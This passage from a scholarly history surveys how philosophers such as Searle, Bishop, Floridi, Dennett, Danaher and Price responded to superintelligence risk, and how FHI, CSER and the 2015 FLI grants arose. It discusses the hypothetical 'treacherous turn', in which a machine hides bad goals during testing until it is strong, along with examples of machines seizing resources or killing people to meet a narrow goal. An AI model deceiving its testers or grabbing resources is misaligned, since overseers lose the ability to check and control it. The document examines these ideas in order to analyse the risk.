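The citations show that writers on AI risk had read the machine ethicists. Shulman and colleagues took two of their four assumptions from a 2008 paper by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit. Yampolskiy and Fox cited Moor, the Andersons, Wallach and Allen, and Brundage cited six chapters of the Andersons' collection. But most of these writers were looking for the limits of machine ethics, and usually cited it as the position they wanted to go beyond.

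Machine ethicists also read the work on superintelligence and Friendly AI, but gave it less space. Wallach and Allen discussed it in their last chapter and in a reply to critics, and the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* arranged Allen's commentary on Yudkowsky. The philosopher Steve Torrance, who cited two of Yudkowsky's papers, was more welcoming. He wrote in 2012 that the literature on the singularity perhaps did "a service" by drawing attention to how autonomous machines might become, and that this made work in machine ethics more urgent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covered near-term problems and the safety of human-level machines in consecutive sections, but in 2016 Müller still saw a divide between the two kinds of AI ethics.

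Brundage's paper, which addressed both groups, was rarely cited at first. The journal's page for *Risks of general artificial intelligence* showed one citation of Brundage's paper by June 2015. A later library record for Brundage lists 37 works that cite it, all but two from 2017 or later.

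## Philosophers who dismissed superintelligence risk

Most machine ethicists thought work on superintelligence was premature, but several other philosophers thought it was a mistake. From late 2014 they were usually reacting to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, or to the warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that followed it. Some argued that machines have no minds and so can't want to hurt anyone. Others said people believe in the singularity on faith, or that the subject distracts from dangers closer at hand. Even if correct, none of these objections addresses the theses themselves.

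### Machines without motives

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, reviewed *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books in October 2014, together with a book by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. His objection depends on a distinction between things that exist regardless of what anybody thinks and things that exist only because conscious people treat them in a certain way. In an exchange with Floridi, also printed in the Review, he explained that a conscious thought carries information by itself, while a temperature gauge carries it only because somebody can read it.

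Searle held that a computer's intelligence and motives are like the gauge's information. Garry Kasparov could play chess because he was conscious of things like a threat to his queen. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it didn't literally play chess, and a computer can't literally want to destroy us either. Searle agreed that somebody could program robots to kill everyone in sight. Peter Levine's blog post *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* compares this to misusing fire or nuclear reactions.

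Searle anticipated the reply that behaviour is all that matters. He accepted it for flying planes and winning at chess, but thought a malicious superintelligence was different because its malice would have to be real. Bill Hibbard, whose smile-recognising machines Yudkowsky had criticised, answered him on 20 September, before the issue's cover date, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). Hibbard argued that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. He also listed dangers that require no malice, such as a machine tampering with the people whose approval it is supposed to earn. Yudkowsky had found a very similar flaw in Hibbard's own proposal.

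*Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gives a real case of harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The reply also quotes Stuart Russell on why a capable machine might do harm without meaning to. Russell says that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values.

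Suppose a machine divides ten units of water between a factory and a village, and its only goal is to maximize the factory's output. It will give all ten units to the factory. The machine isn't hostile to the village, but the villagers would get no less water if it were.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made the same point in Searle's own terms. In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, he notes that Searle had admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would have something that functioned as a desire, which Häggström calls a "z-desire" (the z is for "zombie"). Chess programs already have z-desires. A program that tunes itself by playing thousands of fast games may come to put both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent will lose just as badly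 as if the program had real desires. Häggström sees no reason why a paperclip maximiser couldn't form a z-desire to wipe out humanity in the same way.

I think these replies succeed against Searle's conclusion, even if he is right about consciousness.

 

Searle could instead claim that a system without understanding would never be capable enough to threaten anybody. MIRI concedes that planning as well as a human might require something like consciousness. But Searle can't easily make this argument, because he has admitted that a program might match all of a brain's outward behavior.

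Bostrom had tried to keep consciousness and intentionality out of his book. He called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience) and wrote in a footnote that "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage, and he told readers that Bostrom expected intelligent computers "soon". In the survey Bostrom ran with Müller, the 100 most cited AI authors gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and Bostrom thought the respondents had put too little weight on later dates.

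Some philosophers now reject Searle's premise as well. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out a framework for assessing existential risk from AI. In their responses to its critics, they say at least one of the three takes talk of an AI system's goals quite literally, and they cite an argument that covers current language models.

### Bishop's humanity gap

Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that mindless machines will fall short of human minds. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter Müller added to his 2016 book, Bishop claims that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight. He follows Searle on understanding and Roger Penrose on insight. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic has a true sentence that it can't prove. Penrose argued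 that a human mathematician could nevertheless see that the sentence was true.

Bishop calls his own argument about consciousness "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot feels pain because it runs a certain program. One run of the program, with fixed inputs, is a series of states A, B, C and D. A rock also passes through a series of states as its atoms move, and anyone can pair those states with A, B, C and D in order. In this sense the rock has gone through the same computation, so if the computation is enough for pain, the rock feels pain too. The same argument applies to every feeling and every object. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program is enough for consciousness.

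A defender of machine consciousness can answer that the rock matches the program on only one run. With different inputs, the robot would have acted differently, and nothing in the pairing ensures that the rock would still have matched the program. It is hard to say whether consciousness could depend on what a system would have done. Bishop lists several published critics of his argument, including Chalmers.

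Bishop infers from the three arguments that there is a "humanity gap", meaning that however good AI becomes, a human mind working with it will be more powerful than the AI alone. This doesn't follow, because a human improves a machine's performance only by contributing something the task needs and knowing when not to interfere. A grandmaster who overrules a much stronger chess program will usually make the position worse, even though he is conscious. Bishop would have to show that consciousness improves performance in the tasks that matter for power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.

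Bishop also asks why a robot would try to subjugate mankind unless an engineer had explicitly programmed it to. The instrumental convergence thesis is an attempt to answer that question, but he doesn't discuss it there. One of his own examples helps his opponents, because it involves programs producing a result that nobody had programmed them to produce. In April 2011, two sellers' programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until an out-of-print book about flies cost about $23.7 million.

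Bishop told the story to illustrate what he calls "artificial stupidity", which worries him most in weapons. He served on an international committee for the control of military robots, and he doubted that these robots could tell combatants from civilians. He quotes a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but an autonomous weapon might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Bishop also feared that armed robots on the Korean border could turn a minor incursion into a nuclear confrontation.

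Bishop wrote that Hawking was "essentially correct to flag up an existential danger" from autonomous machines, and wrong only about the singularity. Müller summarises Bishop's chapter as denying that there is good reason to worry about existential risk from AI, which isn't quite Bishop's position.

### Belief as faith

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, compare believers in the singularity to religious believers. They consider events that would be momentous, are remote in time and have never been observed, with the miracles of Christianity as their main examples. They argue that a rationalist would want a proof before believing in such an event, and an empiricist would want good evidence. They find neither proof nor good evidence for the singularity and conclude that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith. In the version printed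 in *Singularity Hypotheses*, written with Paul Bello, they add that they are not claiming the singularity won't happen.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" mainly targets Chalmers's argument. To show that his first premise isn't certain, the paper supposes, as Bringsjord did in the symposium on Chalmers, that human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov, in one of the two printed replies, objected that cognitive science gives no reason to believe this about human minds. He was probably right, but the premise is uncertain as long as the supposition might be true.

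But a premise can be uncertain and still be likely. If someone gives Chalmers's first premise an 80 per cent chance, and each of the other two an 80 per cent chance if the one before it is true, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Such a person may be wrong about the numbers, but isn't relying on faith and has good reason to worry. In a footnote, Bringsjord and his co-authors set aside beliefs that decision theory might require, as in Pascal's wager. That leaves out the case for precaution, which Chalmers had made from a 1 per cent chance and Müller from a 3 per cent one, without asking anyone to believe that the singularity was coming.

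In the other reply, the novelist Vernor Vinge said that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. He argued that people planning for an uncertain future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He granted that faith leads some entrepreneurs to fail, but thought that without it we would lose or delay many innovations. He also answered the complaint that nobody had said how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. A program that could pass for a human in conversation but ran much faster would already be what he called "weak superhumanity".

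Diane Proudfoot's chapter in the same book is about the hope of living for ever as software. She finds close parallels with Christian and Jewish ideas of resurrection, and considers whether people adopt such beliefs to manage their fear of death. She also argues that if a computer could run several copies of your mind, none would have a better claim than the others to be you, and that making only one copy wouldn't improve its claim. In a reply in the book, Francis Heylighen accepted the religious parallels but called the argument about identity "analytic nitpicking". Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world.

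Even if this history is right, it doesn't show that the beliefs are false, as Proudfoot says in a note. The history also explains the hopes better than the fears. Someone afraid of dying might want to believe in digital immortality, but would get little comfort from believing that a machine will kill everyone. But an apocalypse can include disaster before salvation, so Geraci's account might explain some of the fears too.

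Eric Steinhart had argued that perfected posthumans would be sensitive to their moral obligations. Proudfoot replied that this treats them as if they were human, and that we may be no better at working out their moral attitudes than theologians are at working out God's. On this point she is close to Bostrom, since a defender of his orthogonality thesis could say much the same.

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti's "slowdown hypothesis", also published in *The Singularity Hypothesis*, disputed how fast AI would advance rather than the believers' motives. According to the book's contents list, the editors assigned the reply to Yudkowsky. Like the volume's other doubts about speed, the hypothesis does not challenge the claims about a machine's goals.

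### A distraction from nearer dangers

Daniel Dennett, who had contributed to the symposium on Chalmers, returned to the subject when the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) compares the singularity to the rumour that you will die if you sneeze, belch and fart at the same time. He argues that both are just plausible enough to pass on and have a punchline that makes people shudder.

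Dennett thought the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step toward ceding that authority makes sense by itself. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, patients will want its verdict, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. But people tend to overestimate how much such programs understand, and will be tempted to trust them with tasks they weren't designed for. People may also lose the skills they would need if the machines stopped working.

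Dennett's description of this danger is convincing, and it doesn't conflict with Bostrom's. People used to obeying a reliable machine would struggle to notice that a more capable one had the wrong goal. Dennett offers no evidence that attention to superintelligence distracts from overreliance on machines, and the same people may well pay attention to both.

Floridi was less polite in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), published in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers. He described two rival churches. The Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming, that it may dominate us, and that our generation must prevent this. The "AItheists", such as Searle, believe that true AI is impossible and that there is nothing to discuss. Floridi thought both were wrong, and called the Singularitarians'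 worry "irresponsibly distracting", a preoccupation of rich societies that forget about poverty, famine and environmental disaster.

Floridi repeated a joke from *The Economist* that the average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and weighs over 30 now, so at this rate turkeys will be as big as humans in 150 years. His point, which Theodore Modis also made in *Singularity Hypotheses*, was that growth follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on Moore's law, as Kurzweil did, but it doesn't show where AI will level off, and the ceiling for machines needn't be anywhere near human intelligence.

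Floridi concedes that if a superintelligence appeared, "we would be in deep trouble". He thinks this is no more interesting than saying the same about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. But much of the dispute with Kantians and moral realists was about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous at all, and Floridi grants that it would. His dismissal therefore depends on his claim that true AI is "utterly implausible". He supports this by saying that we have no idea how to begin engineering it.

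MIRI had already answered a similar argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, on the grounds that not knowing how to build something is different from knowing that it will take a long time. Somebody in 1850 who knew of all the failed attempts at flight had reason to doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but no reason to be sure that flight was centuries away. MIRI added that a long wait may not help, because if AI is 200 years away, safe AI might be 250 years away.

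Floridi's own account of technology poses another problem for his argument. He says that machines outperform us in more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", partly because we have rebuilt the world to suit them. If he is right, machines can become powerful without what he calls true AI. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine that did everything better than people would qualify even if it understood nothing.

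Searle and Floridi agreed that existing computers can't think, but they argued about whether reality is made of information. Neither mentioned Bostrom in that dispute. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Floridi called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided", and Searle called Floridi's views exaggerated and implausible.

Alva Noë, another philosopher at Berkeley, was gentler. In *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, written for the American broadcaster NPR, Noë (2015) calls the singularity a fantasy but uses it to ask whether the weak can ever persuade the strong that they matter. He suggests that machines smarter than us might also be more reasonable, which is the hope the orthogonality thesis was meant to discourage.

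### Danaher on hidden motives

John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway who writes on philosophy, read *Superintelligence* more patiently. His blog series on the book began in July 2014 with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, which considered whether a very intelligent machine would discover moral truths that moved it to act well. Bostrom had answered that intelligence might not bring the right beliefs. Danaher compared this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution might produce false but useful beliefs, because it favors whatever helps an organism survive. A machine might likewise achieve its goals without learning the truth about morality. Danaher was inclined to accept some version of the moral objection, but thought it too uncertain to rely on. Given the stakes, he recommended proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

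Danaher's main criticism, *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* (2015), appeared in *Minds and Machines* and examines what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An obvious safety measure is to test a machine in confinement and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a machine with bad goals would also behave well, because it would know that people were watching and that it was still weak. It would turn on them only when it was strong enough to win.

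Danaher noticed that some religious philosophers argue much as Bostrom does. Atheists point to terrible suffering with no apparent purpose and conclude that it probably has none. "Sceptical theists" reply that God's mind is so far beyond ours that we shouldn't expect to see his reasons, so our failure to find any is not evidence that there are none. Bostrom likewise argues that we can't draw such a conclusion about a superior mind from what we can observe.

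If God may have hidden reasons for permitting any evil, as the theists reply, he may also have hidden reasons for deceiving us. It then becomes hard to say what we know about him or whether we ought to prevent a particular evil. In a summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher says that the treacherous turn raises significant problems of the same kind. If good behaviour never counts as evidence that a machine is safe, it is hard to see what would. Danaher notes that the treacherous turn undermines only what we infer about AI, while the theists' reply undermines everything we infer from experience.

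The treacherous turn makes a safety test worthless only if machines with bad goals are always clever and careful enough to pass it, and weak machines probably aren't. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine has bad goals, and it passes the test. If every bad machine would pass, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If half of them would fail, the chance falls to about 5 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.95).

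Danaher thinks the comparison could be used in two opposite ways. Someone might take it as a reductio ad absurdum of the argument for AI risk, because a view that lets no evidence reassure us looks like a bad one. Or they might accept the view's consequences and treat the impossibility of checking a machine as a further reason to join those warning about the risk. Danaher doesn't choose between these, but concludes that both sides need to settle what sort of possibility justifies worry. In a note, he says that an infinitesimal chance of catastrophe shouldn't count, but that a chance of 5 or 10 per cent might, given the stakes.

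The analogy is weaker in one respect that helps the engineers, because they can examine a machine in ways that nobody can examine God. They can inspect its code, run it thousands of times, or give it situations in which it has no reason to suspect a test. Danaher's dilemma therefore points to the practical task of finding evidence about a machine's goals that doesn't depend on its good behaviour.

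Few other philosophers had reviewed *Superintelligence* at any length by the end of 2015. One reviewer went through it chapter by chapter and highlighted Bostrom's idea that the order in which people develop new technologies may matter. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) is a response to Searle by a writer who sympathised with his views about minds but still didn't find him reassuring.

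### Venues and forecasts

None of the seven dismissals in this section that date from 2012 or later, including Searle's and Floridi's, appeared in a refereed journal.

 

Most of the philosophers who dismissed superintelligence risk did so outside academic journals. Bringsjord and his co-authors, Proudfoot, and Plebe and Perconti wrote chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose editors say its chapters were peer-reviewed. Bishop's chapter, in another edited book, grew out of a short essay in an online magazine. Searle wrote for a literary magazine, Dennett for a website and Floridi for a newsletter. The main exceptions are Dreyfus's 2012 article in *Minds and Machines* and the sceptical commentaries on Chalmers. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, which takes Bostrom seriously, was also peer-reviewed, and the University of Galway's page for it lists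 14 citations.

A referee who knew Bostrom's book would very likely have asked Searle about its footnote on intentionality. Searle's essay is no worse as philosophy for appearing in a magazine, though, and far more people probably read it than read Danaher.

Several of the critics' factual claims have held up poorly. Plebe and Perconti proposed their slowdown hypothesis in 2012, the same year that, as Bishop recounts, a Google network learned by itself to recognise cats from ten million YouTube images. Later systems built on the same general approach now converse, translate and write software on request. Bringsjord and his co-authors had set the challenge of automatically writing programs from simple mathematical descriptions. Vinge was right to be unimpressed by this challenge, which he thought sounded feasible even in 2012.

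Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest based on Turing's test, before 16 July 2018. No program did. But he had described the existing entrants as little better than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and within a few years of his deadline that description no longer fit the best programs. His claim that nobody knows how to begin is also much harder to defend now. He still dismisses the danger, and *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) calls it a sci-fi distraction.

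Bishop's humanity gap is also a forecast. He expected machines to keep lacking consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and a human working with an AI to remain more powerful than the AI alone, but he set no date for checking this. Searle's argument about consciousness, Bishop's about the rock and Proudfoot's about copied minds don't depend on forecasts, so no advance in AI could refute them. They are also irrelevant to whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, and no advance in AI could change that. Dennett's warning is more pressing now, because people can hand over far more decisions to machines than they could in 2015.

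## Philosophers who campaigned on AI risk

While Searle and Floridi were telling the public not to worry about superintelligence, a few other philosophers were founding institutes, raising money and writing for newspapers to get it studied. Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and feared that catastrophe was the default outcome. Others thought only that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out, and that someone should therefore fund research on the risk. One can hold this weaker view while doubting all four of the early claims.

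David Chalmers took a position between the weaker view and Bostrom's. He accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion but was unsure what the resulting machines would value. He recalls first seeing the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and he spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009. Chalmers campaigned through talks and articles, while philosophers at Oxford and Cambridge also built institutions.

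### Bostrom and Ord at Oxford

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin had given Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and FHI received a small part of it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough repeats a story that Bostrom got his chance when he sat next to Martin at a donor dinner. The institute belonged to both the Faculty of Philosophy and the interdisciplinary school that Martin had paid for.

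Sandberg (2024), who joined FHI in 2006, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. FHI's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom had only three salaried researchers, and they felt they had to publish papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics, to keep their funding. AI became a major focus after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety.

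Sandberg lists the main sums FHI received. Martin's school provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014 for work on future technology. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million from 2013 to 2016 for research on whether insurers' shared models of catastrophe could all fail together, which had little to do with AI. Private donors gave £760,000 before 2016. The list seems to leave out the EU money, but it suggests that FHI was fairly small while Bostrom was developing his theses.

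Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to measure which charitable efforts do the most good. His main contribution to the study of existential risk in these years was about method. In 2010, he, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand published a paper on very small risks, with particle accelerators as their main example. They pointed out that when an argument puts the chance of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may be much larger.

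Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If one such calculation in a thousand is badly wrong, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, then mistakes contribute a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The same reasoning applies to a philosopher who is nearly certain that superintelligence is impossible or that it would be kind. It supports the weaker view and does not depend on Bostrom's theses. But it requires an estimate of the risk if the reassuring argument is wrong, and there is no agreed way to make that estimate for AI.

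### Price's taxi ride

In 2011 Huw Price, who was about to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, the cosmologist who had written the cautious foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

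Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, explained his reasons to readers of *The New York Times*. His argument has three steps:

1. Human intelligence is a biological accident. Evolution had to produce a brain that fits through the birth canal and runs on roughly 1,000 calories a day, and it had to start from whatever animals already existed.
2. This level of intelligence has hardly changed for thousands of years, and our success depends on it. Price compares it to a mountain, like Mount Fuji, on whose peak we have always lived.
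3. Technology will probably let us escape the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

If this is right, the most important constant in human life will start to change. Price saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would come through the change in reasonable shape, and thought this was reason enough for concern.

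Price expected most resistance to the third step. He replied to people who said that nobody knows what intelligence is by suggesting that we look at what it does, which is mainly to let us control our surroundings. A machine might control the planet better than we do even if it never wrote philosophy or appreciated the sublime. Hibbard and Häggström later gave much the same answer to Searle, whose review appeared 21 months after Price published his argument.

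He also asked sceptics how far they thought AI could get, and whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to say what biology does next that no machine could do. This is a good challenge to anyone who says human-level AI is impossible. It is less effective against someone who thinks human-level AI is just very difficult, because the difficulty might come from a long series of hard problems rather than a single barrier.

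Price took surprisingly little from the early arguments. He credits Good with the intelligence explosion, but his own case doesn't depend on machines that design better machines. He comes closest to the other theses with the example of an automated furniture factory that finds it could make far more by seizing resources people need to survive. The example combines a trivial goal with great ability, as the orthogonality thesis allows, and the factory seeks resources, as the convergence thesis predicts. But Price attributes the worry to other people and doesn't defend either thesis. A Kantian could accept all three of his steps and still expect the new machines to treat us well. Price's mountain doesn't help decide this, since he mentions that some species, such as rats and cockroaches, have benefited from our success.

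So Price held the weaker view. He said he hadn't seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was that day, and he claimed no great expertise. Borrowing an analogy from Tallinn, he compared research on the risk to wearing a seat belt. This is a better comparison than Müller's plane, because a seat belt only reduces a danger and, as Price admitted, occasionally makes things worse. But evidence from many crashes shows that seat belts usually help, and nobody had comparable evidence about research on superintelligence.

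A post on the forum LessWrong, *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI*, said the essay contained nothing new to regular readers but welcomed the mainstream attention. That seems fair. Price contributed a clear style and the standing of a Cambridge chair, but others had already made the case in more detail.

CSER's founders also worried about other dangers. Rees wrote mostly about biotechnology, and Price mentions a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria and found AI risk far-fetched. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Price's work at CSER, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price*. In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust announced £10 million for a second centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. WordDisk's *Huw Price*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, lists him as academic director of both centres.

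### The 2015 letter and its grants

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston and paid for its conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The conference led to an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". About 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Signing didn't commit anyone to the early arguments, because a person can want AI to be reliable without expecting superintelligence.

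The Future of Life Institute advertised the AI researchers who had signed, not the philosophers. Its announcement of the grants that followed, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, described a long list of these researchers, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk gave $10 million because, he said, "all these leading AI researchers" were saying that AI safety was important. Open Philanthropy (2017), a funder with an interest in AI risk, put its own contribution at $1,186,000.

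About 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and FLI chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Most of the projects were in computer science, but four of the grants went to philosophers or to people working closely with them:

- **Nick Bostrom, Oxford:** $1,500,000 for a strategic research centre on AI, run jointly with CSER.
- **Vincent Conitzer, Duke:** $200,000 to build moral judgement into AI systems. Conitzer held posts in computer science, economics and philosophy, and Duke University lists the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong as co-investigator.
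- **Wendell Wallach, Yale:** $180,000 for workshops on keeping autonomous machines under control.
- **Peter Asaro, The New School:** $116,974 for a study of who should be liable when autonomous systems cause harm.

These four grants total about $2 million, and Bostrom's accounts for three-quarters of that. His was the only one mainly about superintelligence. Conitzer's team wanted to add rights, family roles and past promises to systems that considered only the consequences of their decisions. Asaro was interested in machines such as driverless cars. Wallach had complained about the flood of speculation on superintelligence, and he could take part without changing that view.

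The grant for the new centre was larger than FHI's annual budget, which GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put at about $1 million, though FHI had to share the grant. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the grant would make FHI the largest research institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

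### Did the university names come first?

FHI had carried Oxford's name for seven years when Bostrom published his refereed article on the two theses in *Minds and Machines*. By then, Yudkowsky had reached readers through a book that Bostrom, FHI's director, co-edited for Oxford University Press, and had spoken at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. Anyone who took Yudkowsky more seriously because of Oxford was relying on Bostrom's judgement and on work that had mostly been about other subjects.

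Cambridge is a less clear case, since Chalmers's journal article appeared two years before CSER was founded. But Price had made his reputation in other areas of philosophy, including the philosophy of time. His chair was some evidence that he could tell a good argument from a bad one, but he had no special knowledge of AI.

There can be good reasons to fund a subject before referees have examined it. Sandberg points out that funders like subjects with prestige, a track record and an obvious home in some discipline, and that FHI's had none of these. If nobody works on a question, few people are qualified to referee papers about it, so somebody may have to fund the first few years of research on trust. The danger is that the subject then becomes respectable before anyone has tested its claims. Open Philanthropy later thought the 2015 grants had increased the "perceived legitimacy" of AI safety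 research, although it was unsure by how much. The most searching refereed criticism of the two theses, by Müller and Cannon, by Gallow and by Thorstad, came only in the 2020s.

The supporters were also less independent of one another than their separate institutions suggest. Tallinn helped to found both CSER and FLI, and FLI's largest grant went to a joint centre of CSER and FHI. Musk, who provided most of the money, had publicly praised Bostrom's book. Oxford said that the applications went through a thorough academic review, and nothing suggests that the reviewers favoured friends. But the reviewers were judging research proposals, so a grant from FLI did not show that they agreed with Bostrom.

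Sandberg says openly that FHI favoured "field-building and a form of advocacy", which included convincing other researchers that a new topic deserved their attention. People with that job have an obvious reason to stress the arguments for the topic. Sandberg also warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough's history is more independent, but he relied heavily on former staff because Oxford answered his detailed questions with a short general statement.

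### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI grew quickly after *Superintelligence*, reaching about 40 staff at its peak. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but Sandberg says much of the money remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. It once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account, and staff jokingly called that number of emails one "Oxford". FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

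Oxford said publicly only that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research. According to Ough, it told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. Some former staff blamed FHI as well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became CSER's founding executive director, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom's management in his 2021 resignation letter, saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

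In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for an email from 1996 in which he had made racist claims about intelligence. The university suspended him and investigated. That August, it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

Some of the conflict was about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of the institute. This is second-hand, and none of the stated reasons for the closure concerned whether the arguments about AI are sound. When Ough wrote in November 2024, the same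 faculty still included the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very large questions and which he considered "more academically legible".

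## Textbooks, handbooks and encyclopedias

A computer science textbook introduced students to several of the early arguments for AI risk in 2009. In 2014, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook and a short article in a popular philosophy journal did the same for readers of philosophy. Bostrom co-wrote both, so newcomers often learned the arguments from people who had made them.

### The AI textbook

Russell and Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence* mainly for undergraduates. The book's website listed more than 1,000 schools that had used it, and MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) put the number at 1,200 universities. In the first chapter of the third edition (2009), they call guaranteeing "Friendly AI" a concern and cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper on AI drives. They discuss it mainly in chapter 26 of 27. Each chapter takes about a week to teach, so a lecturer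 with one semester has to leave out many of them, and this one must have been easy to skip.

Russell and Norvig list six risks of AI. They give three and a half pages to the possibility that AI's success might end the human race, and a paragraph or two to each of the others: lost jobs, too much or too little leisure, a lost sense of human uniqueness, misuse, and lost accountability.

They see three ways AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might be wrong about the state of the world, like a missile defence system that detects an attack that isn't happening. It might have the wrong utility function. Or its learning might lead to behaviour that nobody intended. They consider this last danger the most serious.

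Their example of a wrong utility function is one that minimises total human suffering over time. They say people will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise. If that paradise involved one unit of suffering a year and lasted 1,000 years, a machine that counted only suffering would prefer to kill everyone today, as long as doing so caused fewer than 1,000 units. Muehlhauser and Helm used a similar case three years later in their story of the Golem Genie.

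The textbook's discussion of learning quotes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and mentions Omohundro's chess program. It also gives AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, that takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Russell and Norvig conclude that even with a chess program, "if you give it the capability to learn and alter itself, you need safeguards".

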